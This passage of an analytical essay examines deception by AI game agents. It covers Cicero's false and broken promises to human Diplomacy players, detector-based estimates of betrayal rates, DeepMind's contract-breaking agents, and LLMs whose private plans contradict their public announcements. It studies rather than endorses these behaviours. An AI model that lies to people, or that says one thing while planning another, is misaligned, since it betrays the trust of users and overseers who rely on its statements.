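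In the last case, Cicero's servers went down for ten minutes during a game. When Cicero came back, a human player asked where it had been, and it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Emily Dinan, one of Cicero's designers, made the exchange public.

The statement was false, and Park and colleagues suggest that it may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. But Cicero's intents contain only moves, so it had no plan that the message could match or contradict. The language model most likely wrote what a person returning to a game might write, and the filters missed it. The message is therefore hard to call a lie in the strict sense. It could still leave the other player with a false belief, and someone deciding whether to trust the program would want to know that it makes such things up.

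### Did Cicero change its mind?

Meta gave its fullest answer before the survey, in December 2022, when Cicero's designers wrote on Reddit as MetaAI_Official. They said that Cicero doesn't always follow through on what it has discussed because "it may change its mind", but that it does not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert on the team, added that Cicero only ever "lied" by accident. He said the team could see that Cicero meant its messages when it sent them and changed its plans later.

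After the Patterns article, Meta told the New York Post that the models "are trained solely to play the game Diplomacy", according to a blog that reproduces part of the statement (Prophecy Update, 2024). This may be a reason to worry less about Cicero, but it doesn't answer the charge that Cicero deceived people in the game.

Park and colleagues reply that a change of mind cannot explain the North Sea case, because Cicero made its promise to England only after planning with Germany to betray England. A human player who plotted an attack, reassured the victim and then told the accomplice that the victim suspected nothing would almost certainly have had the same plan throughout.

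The argument is weaker for Cicero because it reworked its plan every time it sent or received a message. The order of the messages doesn't show that it kept one plan throughout. Cicero could have planned to attack while writing to Germany, planned to support England after hearing from England, and gone back to the attack plan after hearing from Germany again.

A single message could change Cicero's plan. Meta's team describes a position in which Cicero, playing France, offers England a truce. If England agrees, Cicero predicts that England will retreat and plans to pull back its own fleet. If England's reply is hostile, Cicero plans to use that fleet to attack Edinburgh.

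Other explanations are possible. Cicero's promise to England may have contradicted its plan and slipped past the filter, which missed about a third of such messages in Meta's tests. Or Cicero may have been promising to defend England on a later turn, which the filter did not check.

Cicero's remark to Germany that England expected French support does not prove that any part of Cicero had planned to create that belief, though it sounds more damning because it seems to show awareness of the trick. The language model could read all of Cicero's conversations, including the one with England, when it wrote to Germany, so it could simply have been describing what England had been told. Still, Cicero had apparently gone back to the attack by then, and it did not send England the correction that England needed.

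A log of Cicero's intents could settle most of this. The important entry is the one recorded when Cicero wrote the promise to England.

| What the log shows at the moment of the promise | What follows |
|---|---|
| Cicero's plan includes defending England | The promise was sincere, and Cicero changed its plan afterwards |
| Cicero's plan has its units doing something incompatible | The message was false when Cicero sent it, and the filter missed it |
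| The plan is incompatible, and the value filter had discarded a more truthful message | Cicero sent the false message partly because of how England would react |
| The promise concerns a later turn | There is only a prediction of what a human would do, so there is no real plan to compare |

The case in the third row would be the strongest evidence for Park and colleagues' view, but confirming it requires a record of the rejected messages as well as the intents. Without the original log, a researcher could run Cicero's public code on the position just before the promise. But the planner makes some random choices, so the new plan might differ from Cicero's original plan.

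Which row is right makes little difference to England. A program that regularly leaves allies relying on plans it has abandoned can meet Park and colleagues' definition of deception even if every promise was sincere. But calling the deception "premeditated" is a claim about what the program planned, and the messages alone don't prove that.

Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety, had argued over similar questions. *There doesn't need to be a deception module or a deception neuron* considers an agent that sincerely promises not to attack in some situation, then attacks when the situation arises. As the title suggests, someone who looked inside such an agent for a part devoted to deception would find nothing. One contributor asks whether such unintentional deception would persist as agents become more capable, or whether competition would favour agents that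 understand themselves better. Cicero's games can't be used to answer this, because Cicero never learned from the consequences of its promises.

A commenter in *On the Diplomacy AI* was more troubled by Meta than by Cicero, and objected that the company had talked about "cooperation" while sweeping the program's capacity for deception "under the rug". This is only partly fair, because Screenshot's *Meta’s new AI can deceive and beat humans* quotes Noam Brown as saying that deception "exists on a spectrum", that the team filtered out its most extreme forms, and that Cicero would sometimes "strategically leave out information". But this admission is hard to reconcile with the slogan that Cicero never intentionally backstabs.

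### Twenty-four games with people

The cases show that Cicero misled people, but not how often. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to measure this by running 24 new games. Humans filled 69 of the 168 places, two to four in each game, and copies of Cicero filled the other 99. The researchers recruited the human players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 a game. The players knew they would face a program. They had ten minutes to negotiate each turn, twice as long as in Meta's league.

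The games produced 27,665 messages, 20,270 of them from Cicero. The human players marked each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and each message they received as true or a lie. Before each round of negotiation, they also recorded the moves they were planning.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but copies of it held 59% of the places and would have won about 14 games if they had only been as good as the humans. Its advantage varied by country. Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres as Austria, compared with 1.0 for humans, but its average as Italy was 4.1, compared with 3.9 for humans.

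Wongkamjan and colleagues used an automated detector to find broken promises. They trained a program to translate English messages into a structured description of the moves under discussion. The detector flagged a message as a broken commitment if a player promised a move, or agreed to someone else's proposal, and the move did not appear in that player's final orders. It flagged 0.76% of Cicero's messages to humans and 1.5% of the messages between humans.

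These are shares of all messages, including greetings, questions and small talk, so they don't mean that Cicero kept 99% of its promises. The detector can flag only messages that contain an intended move, and about half of the human messages that the researchers used to develop it contained none. The share of promises that Cicero broke must therefore be higher than 0.76%, possibly much higher.

Cicero also sent more messages, about 205 per seat compared with 107 for humans. The number of flagged messages per player in each game was almost the same, at 1.3 for Cicero and 1.4 for humans. Someone choosing between a human ally and Cicero might care more about the number per player than the rate per message, although some of Cicero's extra messages went to other copies of Cicero.

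### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

To check the detector, experts judged a sample of 4,792 messages. The detector had flagged 39 of them, and the experts agreed with 20, for a precision of 0.51. The experts also found eight cases it had missed, so its recall (the share of real cases it caught) was 20 out of 28, or 0.71.

In one false alarm, Turkey proposed that an Italian unit retreat from Serbia to Budapest, and Italy agreed to do so if the unit was forced out. The detector misclassified this as a promise to move to Serbia and flagged Italy when no such move followed.

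The simplest correction multiplies the number of flagged messages by the precision, to remove false alarms, and divides by the recall, to add the missed cases:

real cases ≈ flagged messages × 0.51 / 0.71.

The detector flagged 53 of Cicero's 6,960 messages to humans, and correction reduces this to about 38, or 0.55%. It flagged 35 of the 2,276 messages between humans, which correction reduces to about 25, or 1.1%. The correction lowers both rates by the same proportion, so humans still break commitments about twice as often per message.

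This assumes that precision is the same for every group, which is unlikely when some groups break more promises than others. Suppose instead that the detector wrongly flags the same share of honest messages in every group. In the sample, it did this to 19 out of 4,764, or 0.4%. If *r* is the real rate, the flagged rate should be

0.714*r* + 0.004(1 − *r*).

Solving this for each group gives the last column of the table.

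| Sender and recipient | Messages | Flagged | Corrected, with equal precision | Corrected, with equal false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 (0.76%) | 0.55% | 0.51% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 (0.58%) | 0.42% | 0.25% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 0.88% | 1.2% |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 1.1% | 1.6% |

On this assumption, humans break commitments to each other about three times as often per message as Cicero breaks commitments to humans. The ratio is this high because false alarms make up a larger share of Cicero's low measured rate than of the humans' higher one.

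Both corrections also assume that the sample was typical, that the experts were right, and that the detector catches the same share of broken commitments by Cicero as by humans. The last assumption matters most, because the difference in the equal-precision column would disappear if the detector caught 71% of the human cases but only about 35% of Cicero's.

Such an error could go in either direction. Cicero bases its messages on specific moves, which should make its promises easier to detect. Humans often reply with a vague "Sure", which the detector sometimes records as a promise to make a move they never mentioned. Humans also lie about alliances, which the detector can't pick up. In one game, a human playing Italy told Cicero, playing Turkey, that they were open to an alliance against Austria. This was a lie, but it named no move for the detector to check.

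The sample is also small, so the true precision could be anywhere from 36% to 66% (based on 39 flagged messages) and the true recall from 53% to 85% (based on 28 real cases). The experts judged whether a message was a lie, which is not quite what the detector flags. Some of its 19 "false alarms" may have been sincere promises that the sender later broke.

The difference between Cicero's 0.76% and the human players' 1.5% is larger than chance would usually produce if every message were independent. But messages from the same game are not independent, and there were only 24 games, so this is moderate evidence that Cicero breaks fewer commitments per message. It is much stronger evidence that Cicero does not betray people far more often than humans do.

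### Why players thought Cicero lied more

The human players had the opposite impression. They marked 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other humans. In a survey with 42 responses, 45% agreed that the human players communicated transparently, and only 17% agreed that the AI players did.

These suspicions are a poor guide to actual lies. When humans wrote to each other, they marked 45 of their own messages as lies. Recipients marked 162 messages as lies, but only five of those were among the 45. If they had marked 162 messages at random, they would have caught about three. Nobody recorded which of Cicero's messages were lies, so the same comparison can't be made for it, but players who could barely recognise human lies were probably no better at recognising a program's.

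Players may have suspected Cicero because they knew that a program was in the game. Cicero also sometimes contradicts itself, which players could have taken for dishonesty. Jonathan May, one of Wongkamjan's co-authors, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that what Cicero says over a game is "garbage" and "not reflective of what it's actually doing". This doesn't necessarily conflict with the low rate of broken commitments, which covers only promises of particular moves and not what Cicero says about its long-term alliances.

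The humans lied to Cicero more than to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues put the rates at 3.7% and 0.6%, but they divide both counts by all the messages that humans sent. As a share of the messages sent to each kind of recipient, the rates are 5.3% and 2.0%, so humans lied to Cicero between two and three times as often, rather than six times. The researchers suggest that players thought Cicero would not hold grudges. If so, the players were largely right, since Cicero does not model how a lie should affect a relationship.

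People's own labels have problems too. In a sample of 1,611 messages from the human players, experts called 16 lies. The senders had marked only three of those as lies, along with 72 others that the experts considered honest. Part of the disagreement arises because players change their minds. A human playing France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as true and then moved an army in. If France meant it at the time, this is what Goff says Cicero does.

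USC Viterbi reports that humans were "more intentionally deceptive" than Cicero, but the study can't quite show that. The human players recorded their own lies, while the study has no such record for Cicero, and it compares the two only on broken commitments.

Cicero was also less persuasive than humans. About 8% of messages from both humans and Cicero suggested a move that the recipient had not planned. The researchers counted a suggestion as successful if the move appeared in the recipient's final orders, though some players may have changed their plans for other reasons. Humans persuaded other humans 21.1% of the time, while Cicero persuaded them 10.9% of the time. Cicero adopted only 8.6% of the moves that humans suggested to it. A player who wants to deceive needs others to act on what they hear, so these figures are evidence against the view that Cicero was a master manipulator.

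The players' distrust may explain part of this result. They were also trying to work out which of their opponents were programs. Their average F-score, which combines the share of their accusations that were right with the share of programs they caught, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end of the game. Players thus became more willing to make correct accusations, and Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero can no longer pass as human when people know it might be there. But the final score doesn't show that players could tell Cicero from a human, because copies of Cicero made up about two thirds of each player's opponents, and a player who accused everyone would also have scored about 0.8.

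### How the examples fit with the averages

Park and colleagues' examples are compatible with the low rates in the 24 games. Cicero sent 5,277 messages in Meta's league. If it broke commitments there at the rate it did with humans in the later games (0.55% corrected, 0.76% uncorrected), it broke about 30 to 40 commitments in the league. A reader searching the transcripts for betrayals should therefore find many, even if Cicero breaks its word less often per message than a typical human.

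An average also gives every message the same weight. Suppose France sends England 50 messages in a game, and 49 of them are harmless. The other is a false promise to defend the North Sea, which leads England to leave its coast exposed. Only 2% of the messages were false, but that one may have made England lose the game. Diplomacy players often build trust over many turns and betray it once, so even a very effective traitor would likely have a low rate of false messages.

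Examples chosen because they look bad can't show how often Cicero misled people, or whether it did so more than the humans in the same games. Park and colleagues have good evidence that Meta's efforts failed to make Cicero reliably keep its commitments, but calling it an "expert liar" goes further than that evidence. "Largely honest" is defensible only as a description of most of its messages, and doesn't justify relying on any particular promise.

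The averages also don't show that Goff's explanation is right. In Meta's filter tests, about 0.9% of the messages that passed contradicted Cicero's plan, slightly more than the share the detector flagged in the later games. The comparison is rough, but false statements could account for many of the broken commitments, and so could changes of plan.

Wongkamjan and colleagues logged Cicero's intents during the 24 games, which came close to providing the missing evidence. But they used the intents to measure persuasion, and recorded only 2,632 of them for 20,270 messages. To separate lies from changes of plan, a future study would need to save the intent behind every message and compare it with both the message and the final orders.

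## Does lying help a Diplomacy player win?

Copies of Cicero won most of the games in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* and broke commitments in few of their messages, but this doesn't show that honesty helped them win. A useful first question in judging whether lying helps a player win is why Diplomacy players listen to each other when nothing they say is binding.

### When talk is worth listening to

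Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it uses up nothing and doesn't bind the sender. Suppose England and France are the last two players, with 17 supply centres each. France can attack either Belgium or Holland, and England can defend only one of them. France announces that it will attack Belgium. It should then attack Holland if England tends to believe such announcements, and Belgium if England tends to assume the opposite. Because France can exploit either tendency, England does best to ignore the message.

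Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, gives the general argument. When two players' interests are exactly opposed, any message that helped the listener would hurt the speaker, who would therefore send a different one. In equilibrium, the speaker might as well babble. (A gullible opponent can still be fooled, but a good player isn't gullible for long.)

With more than two players, two of them can gain at another's expense. Say Germany has one army in Belgium, and England and France each have a unit next to it. Neither can take Belgium without the other's support. The attacker gains a centre, worth 2 points in this example, and the supporter gains 1 point from having a weaker neighbour.

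| | France attacks | France supports |
|---|---|---|
| **England attacks** | Nobody gains | England 2, France 1 |
| **England supports** | England 1, France 2 | Nobody gains |

If England and France can't talk and have no other way to decide who attacks, the best they can do is choose at random. In equilibrium, each attacks two thirds of the time and averages two thirds of a point. Even the supporter does better than that under an agreement. If England promises support and France believes it, France attacks, and England's best move is then to give the support, so England has no reason to lie. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain that talk can be believable whenever a misinformed listener's mistake would also hurt the speaker.

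Most alliances fall between these two cases. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a model of this middle ground in 1982. In a Diplomacy version, Austria could know from talking to Turkey how likely a Turkish attack is, while Italy finds every probability from 0 to 100% equally plausible. Italy will send more help if it thinks an attack is more likely, and Austria wants Italy to overestimate the probability by 10 percentage points.

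Austria can't credibly give an exact number. Italy would subtract 10 percentage points, so Austria would add 20, and so on. But two vague messages can work. Austria says "the border is quiet" when the probability is below 30%, and "I need help" when it is above. Italy takes the first to mean 15% on average and the second to mean 65%. If the real figure is 20%, Austria wants Italy to believe 30%, and 15% is closer to that than 65% is. Austria therefore says the border is quiet, because asking for help would exaggerate the probability too much.

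Two players can usefully tell each other more when their interests are closer. If Austria wants to exaggerate by *b* points, the dividing line falls at 50 − 2*b*. When *b* is 25 or more, there is no dividing line, and Italy should ignore everything Austria tells it about Turkey.

### When a promise is worth keeping

The Belgian example is too easy, because England gains nothing by breaking its promise. Usually an ally who relies on a promise leaves something undefended. Suppose that betraying an ally would bring a one-off gain *G*, and that the alliance is worth *v* on every later turn it lasts. Let δ be the chance that it survives from one turn to the next if nobody betrays anyone. Later cooperation is then worth

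δ*v* + δ²*v* + δ³*v* + … = δ*v* / (1 − δ).

If betrayal ends the alliance for good, a player who cares only about the score should keep the promise as long as *G* is smaller than this. Equivalently, δ must be larger than *G* / (*G* + *v*).

In the table, betrayal gains 10 percentage points of the final score and the alliance is worth 2 points a turn, so the break-even value of δ is 10/12, or about 83%.

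| Situation | Gain from betrayal | Cost of betrayal | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of continuing each turn | 10 | 18 | Keep the promise |
| 80% chance of continuing each turn | 10 | 8 | Break it |
| 80% chance, and a bad reputation costs 5 points in later games | 10 | 13 | Keep the promise |
| Exactly four turns left after this one | 10 | 8 | Break it |

The third row applies only if players can recognise each other from one game to the next. According to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, players in Meta's 2022 league couldn't see one another's usernames during games. A traitor could start the next game without a reputation for betrayal, so the second row applies instead.

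A known last turn discourages honesty more than the fourth row suggests. If England can predict that France will betray it when four turns remain, England should attack one turn earlier. France can predict that too, and the same reasoning pushes the betrayal back towards the start of the game. Real players don't usually reason that far back, but they get more suspicious as the end approaches. Games in Meta's league could end at a turn limit.

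The scoring system also affects how much a player gains by betraying an ally. Suppose England and France hold 12 centres each and two other players hold five each. Meta's scoring divides the score in proportion to the square of each player's centres, so England has 43%. Taking two centres from France would raise that to 57%, a gain of 14 points. If shares were proportional to the number of centres, the same attack would gain only six points. A player with 16 centres has an even stronger reason to betray an ally, because taking two more wins the game outright and ends it before the victim has another turn.

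Meta's league therefore gave players unusually weak reasons to be honest. Honesty should be more useful in longer games between people who know each other. The formula is only a guide, though, because *G* and *v* change with the board every turn, so a player can benefit from keeping an alliance for ten turns and then betraying it on the eleventh. The formula also leaves out revenge, which makes betrayal less attractive because a betrayed ally may go out of its way to hurt the traitor.

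### Agents that make, break and punish agreements

*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) tested how much difference revenge makes. The DeepMind team took a program that played Diplomacy without messages and gave it a simple way to negotiate. The agents agree on contracts that cover only the next turn, and they don't use English.

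The team tried two kinds of contract. In a peace contract, two players agree not to attack each other's units or supply centres, or help anyone else do so. In the other kind, they agree on the exact move of each of their units, and each player can make only one such deal per turn. An agent judges a deal by simulating the next turn with and without it. For exact-move deals, it looks for the one with the largest product of the two sides' gains in their chance of winning. A deal that adds four percentage points to each side's chance scores 16, while one that adds nine to one side and one to the other scores 9. This favours offers the other side is likely to accept.

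Kramár and colleagues first tested agents whose contracts were binding. Agents that negotiated won up to 2.49 times as often as silent ones when their contracts specified exact moves, and up to 1.56 times as often when they used peace contracts. The researchers then let some agents break their contracts and let others respond. They ran 10,000 games for each mixture of agents in most of these comparisons.

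| Agent | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiator | Always keeps its contracts | Beats silent agents |
| Simple Deviator | Makes contracts, then moves as if it hadn't | Beats Baseline Negotiators |
| Conditional Deviator | Breaks a contract whenever it expects to gain, assuming the partner keeps to it | Wins two to three times as often as Baseline Negotiators |
| Binary Negotiator | Keeps its contracts, but stops dealing with anyone who breaks one with it | Greatly reduces the Conditional Deviator's advantage, and sometimes reverses it |
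| Sanctioning Agent | Keeps its contracts, but tries to make anyone who breaks one with it lose | Wins more often than Conditional Deviators when Sanctioning Agents are the majority |

After a betrayal, a Sanctioning Agent picks the move that maximizes its own chance of winning minus the traitor's. Suppose one move would give it an 18% chance and the traitor 30%, while another would give it 16% and the traitor 20%. The first scores −12 and the second −4, so the agent picks the second, giving up two percentage points of its own chance to reduce the traitor's by ten.

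The Conditional Deviator breaks a contract for even a slight gain, so it makes enemies early. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a Learned Deviator, which keeps every contract until the first turn when the gain from breaking one is large enough and the other players are too weak to retaliate effectively. They tuned both thresholds by playing one Learned Deviator against six Sanctioning Agents, with over 40,000 games for each setting.

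The best version kept 99.8% of its peace contracts and 99.7% of its exact-move deals. In most games it never broke one. When it did, it waited on average until turn 82 of 101 with peace contracts and turn 93 of 110 with exact-move deals. With peace contracts, it won only 1.7% more often than a Sanctioning Agent, and with exact-move deals, only 1.0% more often. If every game has one winner, a 1.7% advantage means winning about 14.5% of games instead of 14.25%. Chance alone could produce a gap of this size over 40,000 games, especially since these results come from the best of many settings.

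The Learned Deviator won about 53% of the games in which it broke a contract. The agent waits until its rivals are weak before breaking one, so it was probably winning those games already, and the win rate is not strong evidence that late betrayal helps.

These results fit the formula well. Punishment makes betrayal less worthwhile for most of the game, but this effect weakens near the end, when the victims can no longer do much to retaliate. Kramár and colleagues note that human players often behave the same way, keeping their promises until one crucial betrayal late in the game.

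The agents' game is simpler than one between people, however. A broken contract is always obvious on the next turn, the victim never forgives it, and the traitor can't apologise, make excuses or claim to have misread the board. These differences make honesty more attractive than it would be among people. But the agents also can't warn each other about a traitor, so only the victim punishes the betrayal, which makes honesty less attractive.

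Punishment also puts the punisher at a disadvantage, and the designers built it into the agents rather than letting them learn it. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only close to an equilibrium, because an agent could do slightly better by occasionally breaking contracts or by no longer punishing. DeepMind's *AI for the board game Diplomacy* suggests that repeated games against the same opponents, or a reputation system, might be needed to stop cooperation from gradually eroding.

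### Does Cicero win by talking?

If talk hardly affects who wins, lies can't matter much either. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested whether talk affects Cicero's results with 180 games in which copies of it played all seven countries. In each game, three randomly chosen copies could send messages and the other four were silent. The three used ordinary English in 60 games. In another 60, only their messages about moves got through. In the last 60, the program replaced their messages with random ones from old human games, matched only by sender, recipient and year.

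The researchers compared how many supply centres the copies held after 14 turns of movement, adjusting for the country each had played. The move-only messages did best, but they added only 0.2 centres compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), and neither kind of meaningful message was significantly better than random ones. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres (2.0 to 3.6).

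This is good evidence that Cicero's strength comes mostly from its planner, but it doesn't show that talk is useless. An average player holds just under five centres, so the interval is consistent with an improvement of almost a fifth. The copies also share the same planner, which probably makes them better at predicting each other than at predicting people, so they learn less from messages. And only 7% of the moves that one copy suggested to another changed the other's plans.

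This helps explain the difference from Kramár and colleagues' 2.49. Their negotiators were bound by their contracts, so each knew exactly what its partner would do and could plan around it. A message from Cicero only shifts the recipient's prediction a little. The 180 games also give no direct evidence about lying, since Wongkamjan and colleagues varied how the copies talked but not how honest they were.

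### What expert players say

Andrew Goff of Meta's team thinks lying is mostly a mistake. He told Vice that the best human players learn that "lies are a poor strategy", and he said Cicero also played better when it didn't lie. He said that telling a player it was about to attack them didn't hurt Cicero. Goff does this himself, because a player who admits to attacking is easier to believe when promising not to attack.

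This is a good argument, and the cheap talk models support it, since a promise of peace is informative only if the speaker doesn't make it before every attack. The claim about Cicero is harder to check because Meta's team never tested a less honest version against people. If announcing attacks did no harm, Cicero would hardly have needed its value filter. A top player also has an obvious reason to say that top players don't lie, because future opponents who believe it are more likely to trust that player.

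Edi Birsan, in *Diplomacy*, agrees that elite games contain very few lies and even fewer backstabs. Still, he advises players to place their units so that an ally would gain little from a betrayal, and to make sure the ally knows it, rather than trust the ally's character. In the formula, this makes *G* small instead of relying on a large *v*. He also calls misleading by omission the classic path of diplomats, and explains how to make a flat lie more convincing by attaching a true reason to it.

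Thorin Munro, who runs a long series of Diplomacy games, takes the opposing view in *Applying the Way of the Owl* (2006). He thinks a well-timed lie is vital for anyone who wants to win outright, and compares a player who never lies to a poker player who never bluffs. His favourite lies are ones that could still turn out to be true, such as promising two players support into the same supply centre. He asks whether either promise is a lie before the orders are due, but at least one must be insincere, since he knows he can't keep both.

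Munro also says that the truth matters far more for most of the game, and that a player who gets an early reputation for lying is unlikely to succeed. He and Goff therefore disagree more about whether the rare lie decides the game than about how often to lie.

The evidence favours Goff's view on how often to lie. Constant betrayal wins only against players who don't respond to it, and the Learned Deviator, which Kramár and colleagues tuned purely to win, kept more than 99% of its agreements. The same experiment provides very little support for Munro's view that a rare betrayal decides games, since the best-timed betrayals it found improved the agent's chances by less than a third of a percentage point.

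Betrayal may well work better against people. Munro observes that strong players often forgive a lie and work with the liar again when it suits them, which the Sanctioning Agents never do. In an anonymous game with a turn limit, a human traitor has even less to fear. Testing Munro's claim would require comparing human players who betrayed an ally with those in similar late-game positions who didn't.

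## How do general language models behave when a game rewards lying?

Cicero can only play Diplomacy. GPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose models, which their developers train to follow instructions and be honest with users. To have one of them play Diplomacy, a researcher describes the game in a prompt and asks for messages and orders. Most of these experiments have no separate planner and no filter for false promises, so the same model makes a promise and decides whether to keep it.

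A lie by a general model is harder to interpret than a bluff by DeepNash, which bluffs because bluffing won games in training. The researcher asks the general model to win, and winning may require misleading another player, so a model that lies may be doing what the researcher wants. It may also be imitating the way people write about Diplomacy, a game famous for betrayal. But general models can write out their reasoning privately before they speak, so researchers can compare that reasoning with the messages the models send each other.

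### Broken promises in Diplomacy

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built a harness, software that describes the board in words and passes messages and orders between the models. Each turn has up to three rounds of messages. Every model then writes a private summary of what it has agreed and what it intends to do, rates each other player on a scale from enemy to ally, and finally writes its orders.

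Each model receives a prompt to aim for "world domination" and expand aggressively. The prompt contains no instruction to lie and no rule against it. But under the instructions for the private summary, the model has to state whether it intends to carry out the moves it has agreed to, which suggests that breaking an agreement is an option.

Each tested model played France in 20 games, which ended no later than the in-game year 1925. Devstral-Small, a small open model, played the other six countries. OpenAI's o3 had the highest average score, and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 came second.

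Duffy and colleagues also checked whether four of the models kept their promises, using eight games for each model. One copy of GPT-4o searched France's messages for promises, and another compared these with France's next orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%. The table shows the share of each kind of promise that each model broke. The overall figures for Qwen3 and Mistral-Small are calculated from the rates for each kind of promise and how often the model made it.

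| Model | Not to attack, or to protect | To stay out of a conflict | To attack together | To support a move | All promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% | about 44% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% | about 46% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% | 51.2% |

All four models broke most of their promises to attack or give support. Duffy and colleagues suggest that models keep promises that require little sacrifice and break those that would limit their freedom. But many of the broken promises of support may simply be mistakes. A model can keep a promise to stay out of a conflict by doing nothing, whereas a promise of support requires a correctly written order for the right unit. Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid, and the harness replaced an invalid order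 with an order to stay put if a retry failed. The prompt also listed the moves each unit could make but not the support it could give to other countries, which the model had to work out for itself.

Mistakes are a less likely explanation for the difference between Kimi-K2 and Gemini, which comes mostly from promises not to attack and promises to stay out of conflicts. Kimi-K2 broke these nearly three times as often as Gemini, and keeping them usually takes no skill because the model only has to hold back. Kimi-K2 also made more promises of joint attacks, which all the models often broke, but this explains little of the gap. If it had made the same mixture of promises as Gemini, it would still have broken about 48% of them.

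The judging adds some uncertainty. When three GPT-4o judges with different randomness settings labelled the same 50 messages, they agreed 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. All three were the same model, so they could have made the same mistakes. The judges looked only at what the models promised and did, so the table shows broken commitments, which aren't necessarily lies.

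These percentages are not comparable with the 0.76% of Cicero's messages to humans that a detector flagged as broken commitments, because that figure is a share of all messages, not of promises. Nobody has published how many of Cicero's messages contained promises. If Cicero broke promises as often as Gemini did, only about one in 46 of its messages could have been a promise. That seems too few for a program that writes its messages around planned moves, so Cicero probably kept its promises more often. But GPT-4o also counted vague suggestions beginning "Let's" or "We should" as promises, while Cicero's detector looked for particular moves, and Cicero was playing against people.

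### How people and models negotiate

Models also negotiate differently from people, according to Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*. They had a language model label messages from human games with eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport, apologising and paying compliments, then compared these with messages that language models wrote for the same kind of situation. Further training on human games made the models' tactics more like people's.

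In the human games, players who used any of the eight tactics more often also tended to gain more supply centres that year. The correlation was strongest for talking about moves (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20). But players who are doing well may have more to talk about, and players who used one tactic a lot also tended to write more overall. These correlations also can't show whether honest negotiators do better, because lying is not one of the eight tactics and a false offer of support would count as talk about moves, just as an honest one would.

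### Did the models plan to break their word?

In one of Duffy and colleagues' games, Kimi-K2 played France and Devstral-Small played Italy. In autumn 1906, France demanded that Italy withdraw its armies from Tyrolia and Venice. In return, France would move its army from Piedmont to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarised zone in the Alps. It offered Italy "peace with a secure Italian boot" and threatened war if Italy refused.

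Italy did everything that Kimi-K2, playing France, asked. Before invading Italy, Kimi-K2 wrote in its private diary in spring 1908 that its army in Tuscany was "positioned to threaten Italy", and that moving it to Rome would disrupt Italy's hold on the south.

Duffy and colleagues conclude that Kimi-K2 treats agreements with weaker opponents as temporary conveniences. Kimi-K2's diary entry shows that the invasion was deliberate. But Kimi-K2 wrote the entry more than a year of game time after offering peace, so it can't show whether the offer was a lie.

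Kimi-K2 behaved quite differently as Turkey against o3's Russia. Russia demanded Constantinople in exchange for a ceasefire, and Kimi-K2 handed the city over although it could have defended it. Russia moved on Ankara the next turn and had eliminated Turkey by the end of 1905. These are single games with different countries, but they are a reason to doubt that Kimi-K2 would break half its promises to a stronger opponent.

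*When Agents Lie*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, studied the timing of such decisions more directly. Three models played six simpler games for ten rounds each. In every round, each model wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then acted. If the plan already contradicted the announcement, the model had not changed its mind after speaking.

When models did something other than what they had announced, they had usually planned to. In the conditions with the most deception, this was true of more than 90% of cases. The figure was at least 96% for GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick in two of the games, Diners and El Farol. In the usual version of Diners, a group splits a restaurant bill equally, so each person is tempted to order something expensive because the others share the cost. In El Farol, people decide whether to go to a bar that is pleasant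 only if it isn't crowded, so saying "I'm going" may persuade others to stay at home.

Most of the broken commitments in these conditions were lies, but the share varied between models and games, so it isn't a fixed property of a model. It may be lower in Diplomacy, where a player can receive several new offers between making a promise and writing the order.

A model can also act against its own reasoning by mistake. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* found a "knowing–doing" gap in poker, where models settled on one action in their reasoning and then took another. An agent could presumably break a promise it planned to keep in the same way, and its opponent would see only the broken promise.

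Counting how often a model's private thoughts contradict its public messages can also mislead. A model that writes no private notes can look honest just because there is nothing to compare its messages with. *Deception Scales* reports these counts for So Long Sucker, a game in which players must eventually betray their allies to win. It lists 41 contradictions for Gemini and nine for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. But Gemini used its tool for private thinking 89 times and GPT-OSS never used it, so it is unclear what GPT-OSS's nine messages contradicted.

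### A conspiracy in Blood on the Clocktower

A Diplomacy player can choose to be honest throughout, but some players in the party game Blood on the Clocktower have to deceive others. A small evil team hides among the good players. The evil players know who their teammates are, and one of them, the Demon, kills someone each night. Each day, everyone votes on whom to execute. The good team wins by executing the Demon, so the evil players have to pretend to be good.

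For *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran 386 games in which copies of one model played the good team and copies of another played the evil team. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came first. It was rated about 430 points above Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a gap that corresponds to winning about 92% of the games between them.

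One game had Claude Opus 5.5 as the evil team and Claude Opus 4.6 as the good team. One of the good players was the Saint, whose execution would make the good team lose immediately. One of the evil players had a secret power to become the new Demon if the first one died. Patel calls her the heiress. The game went as follows:

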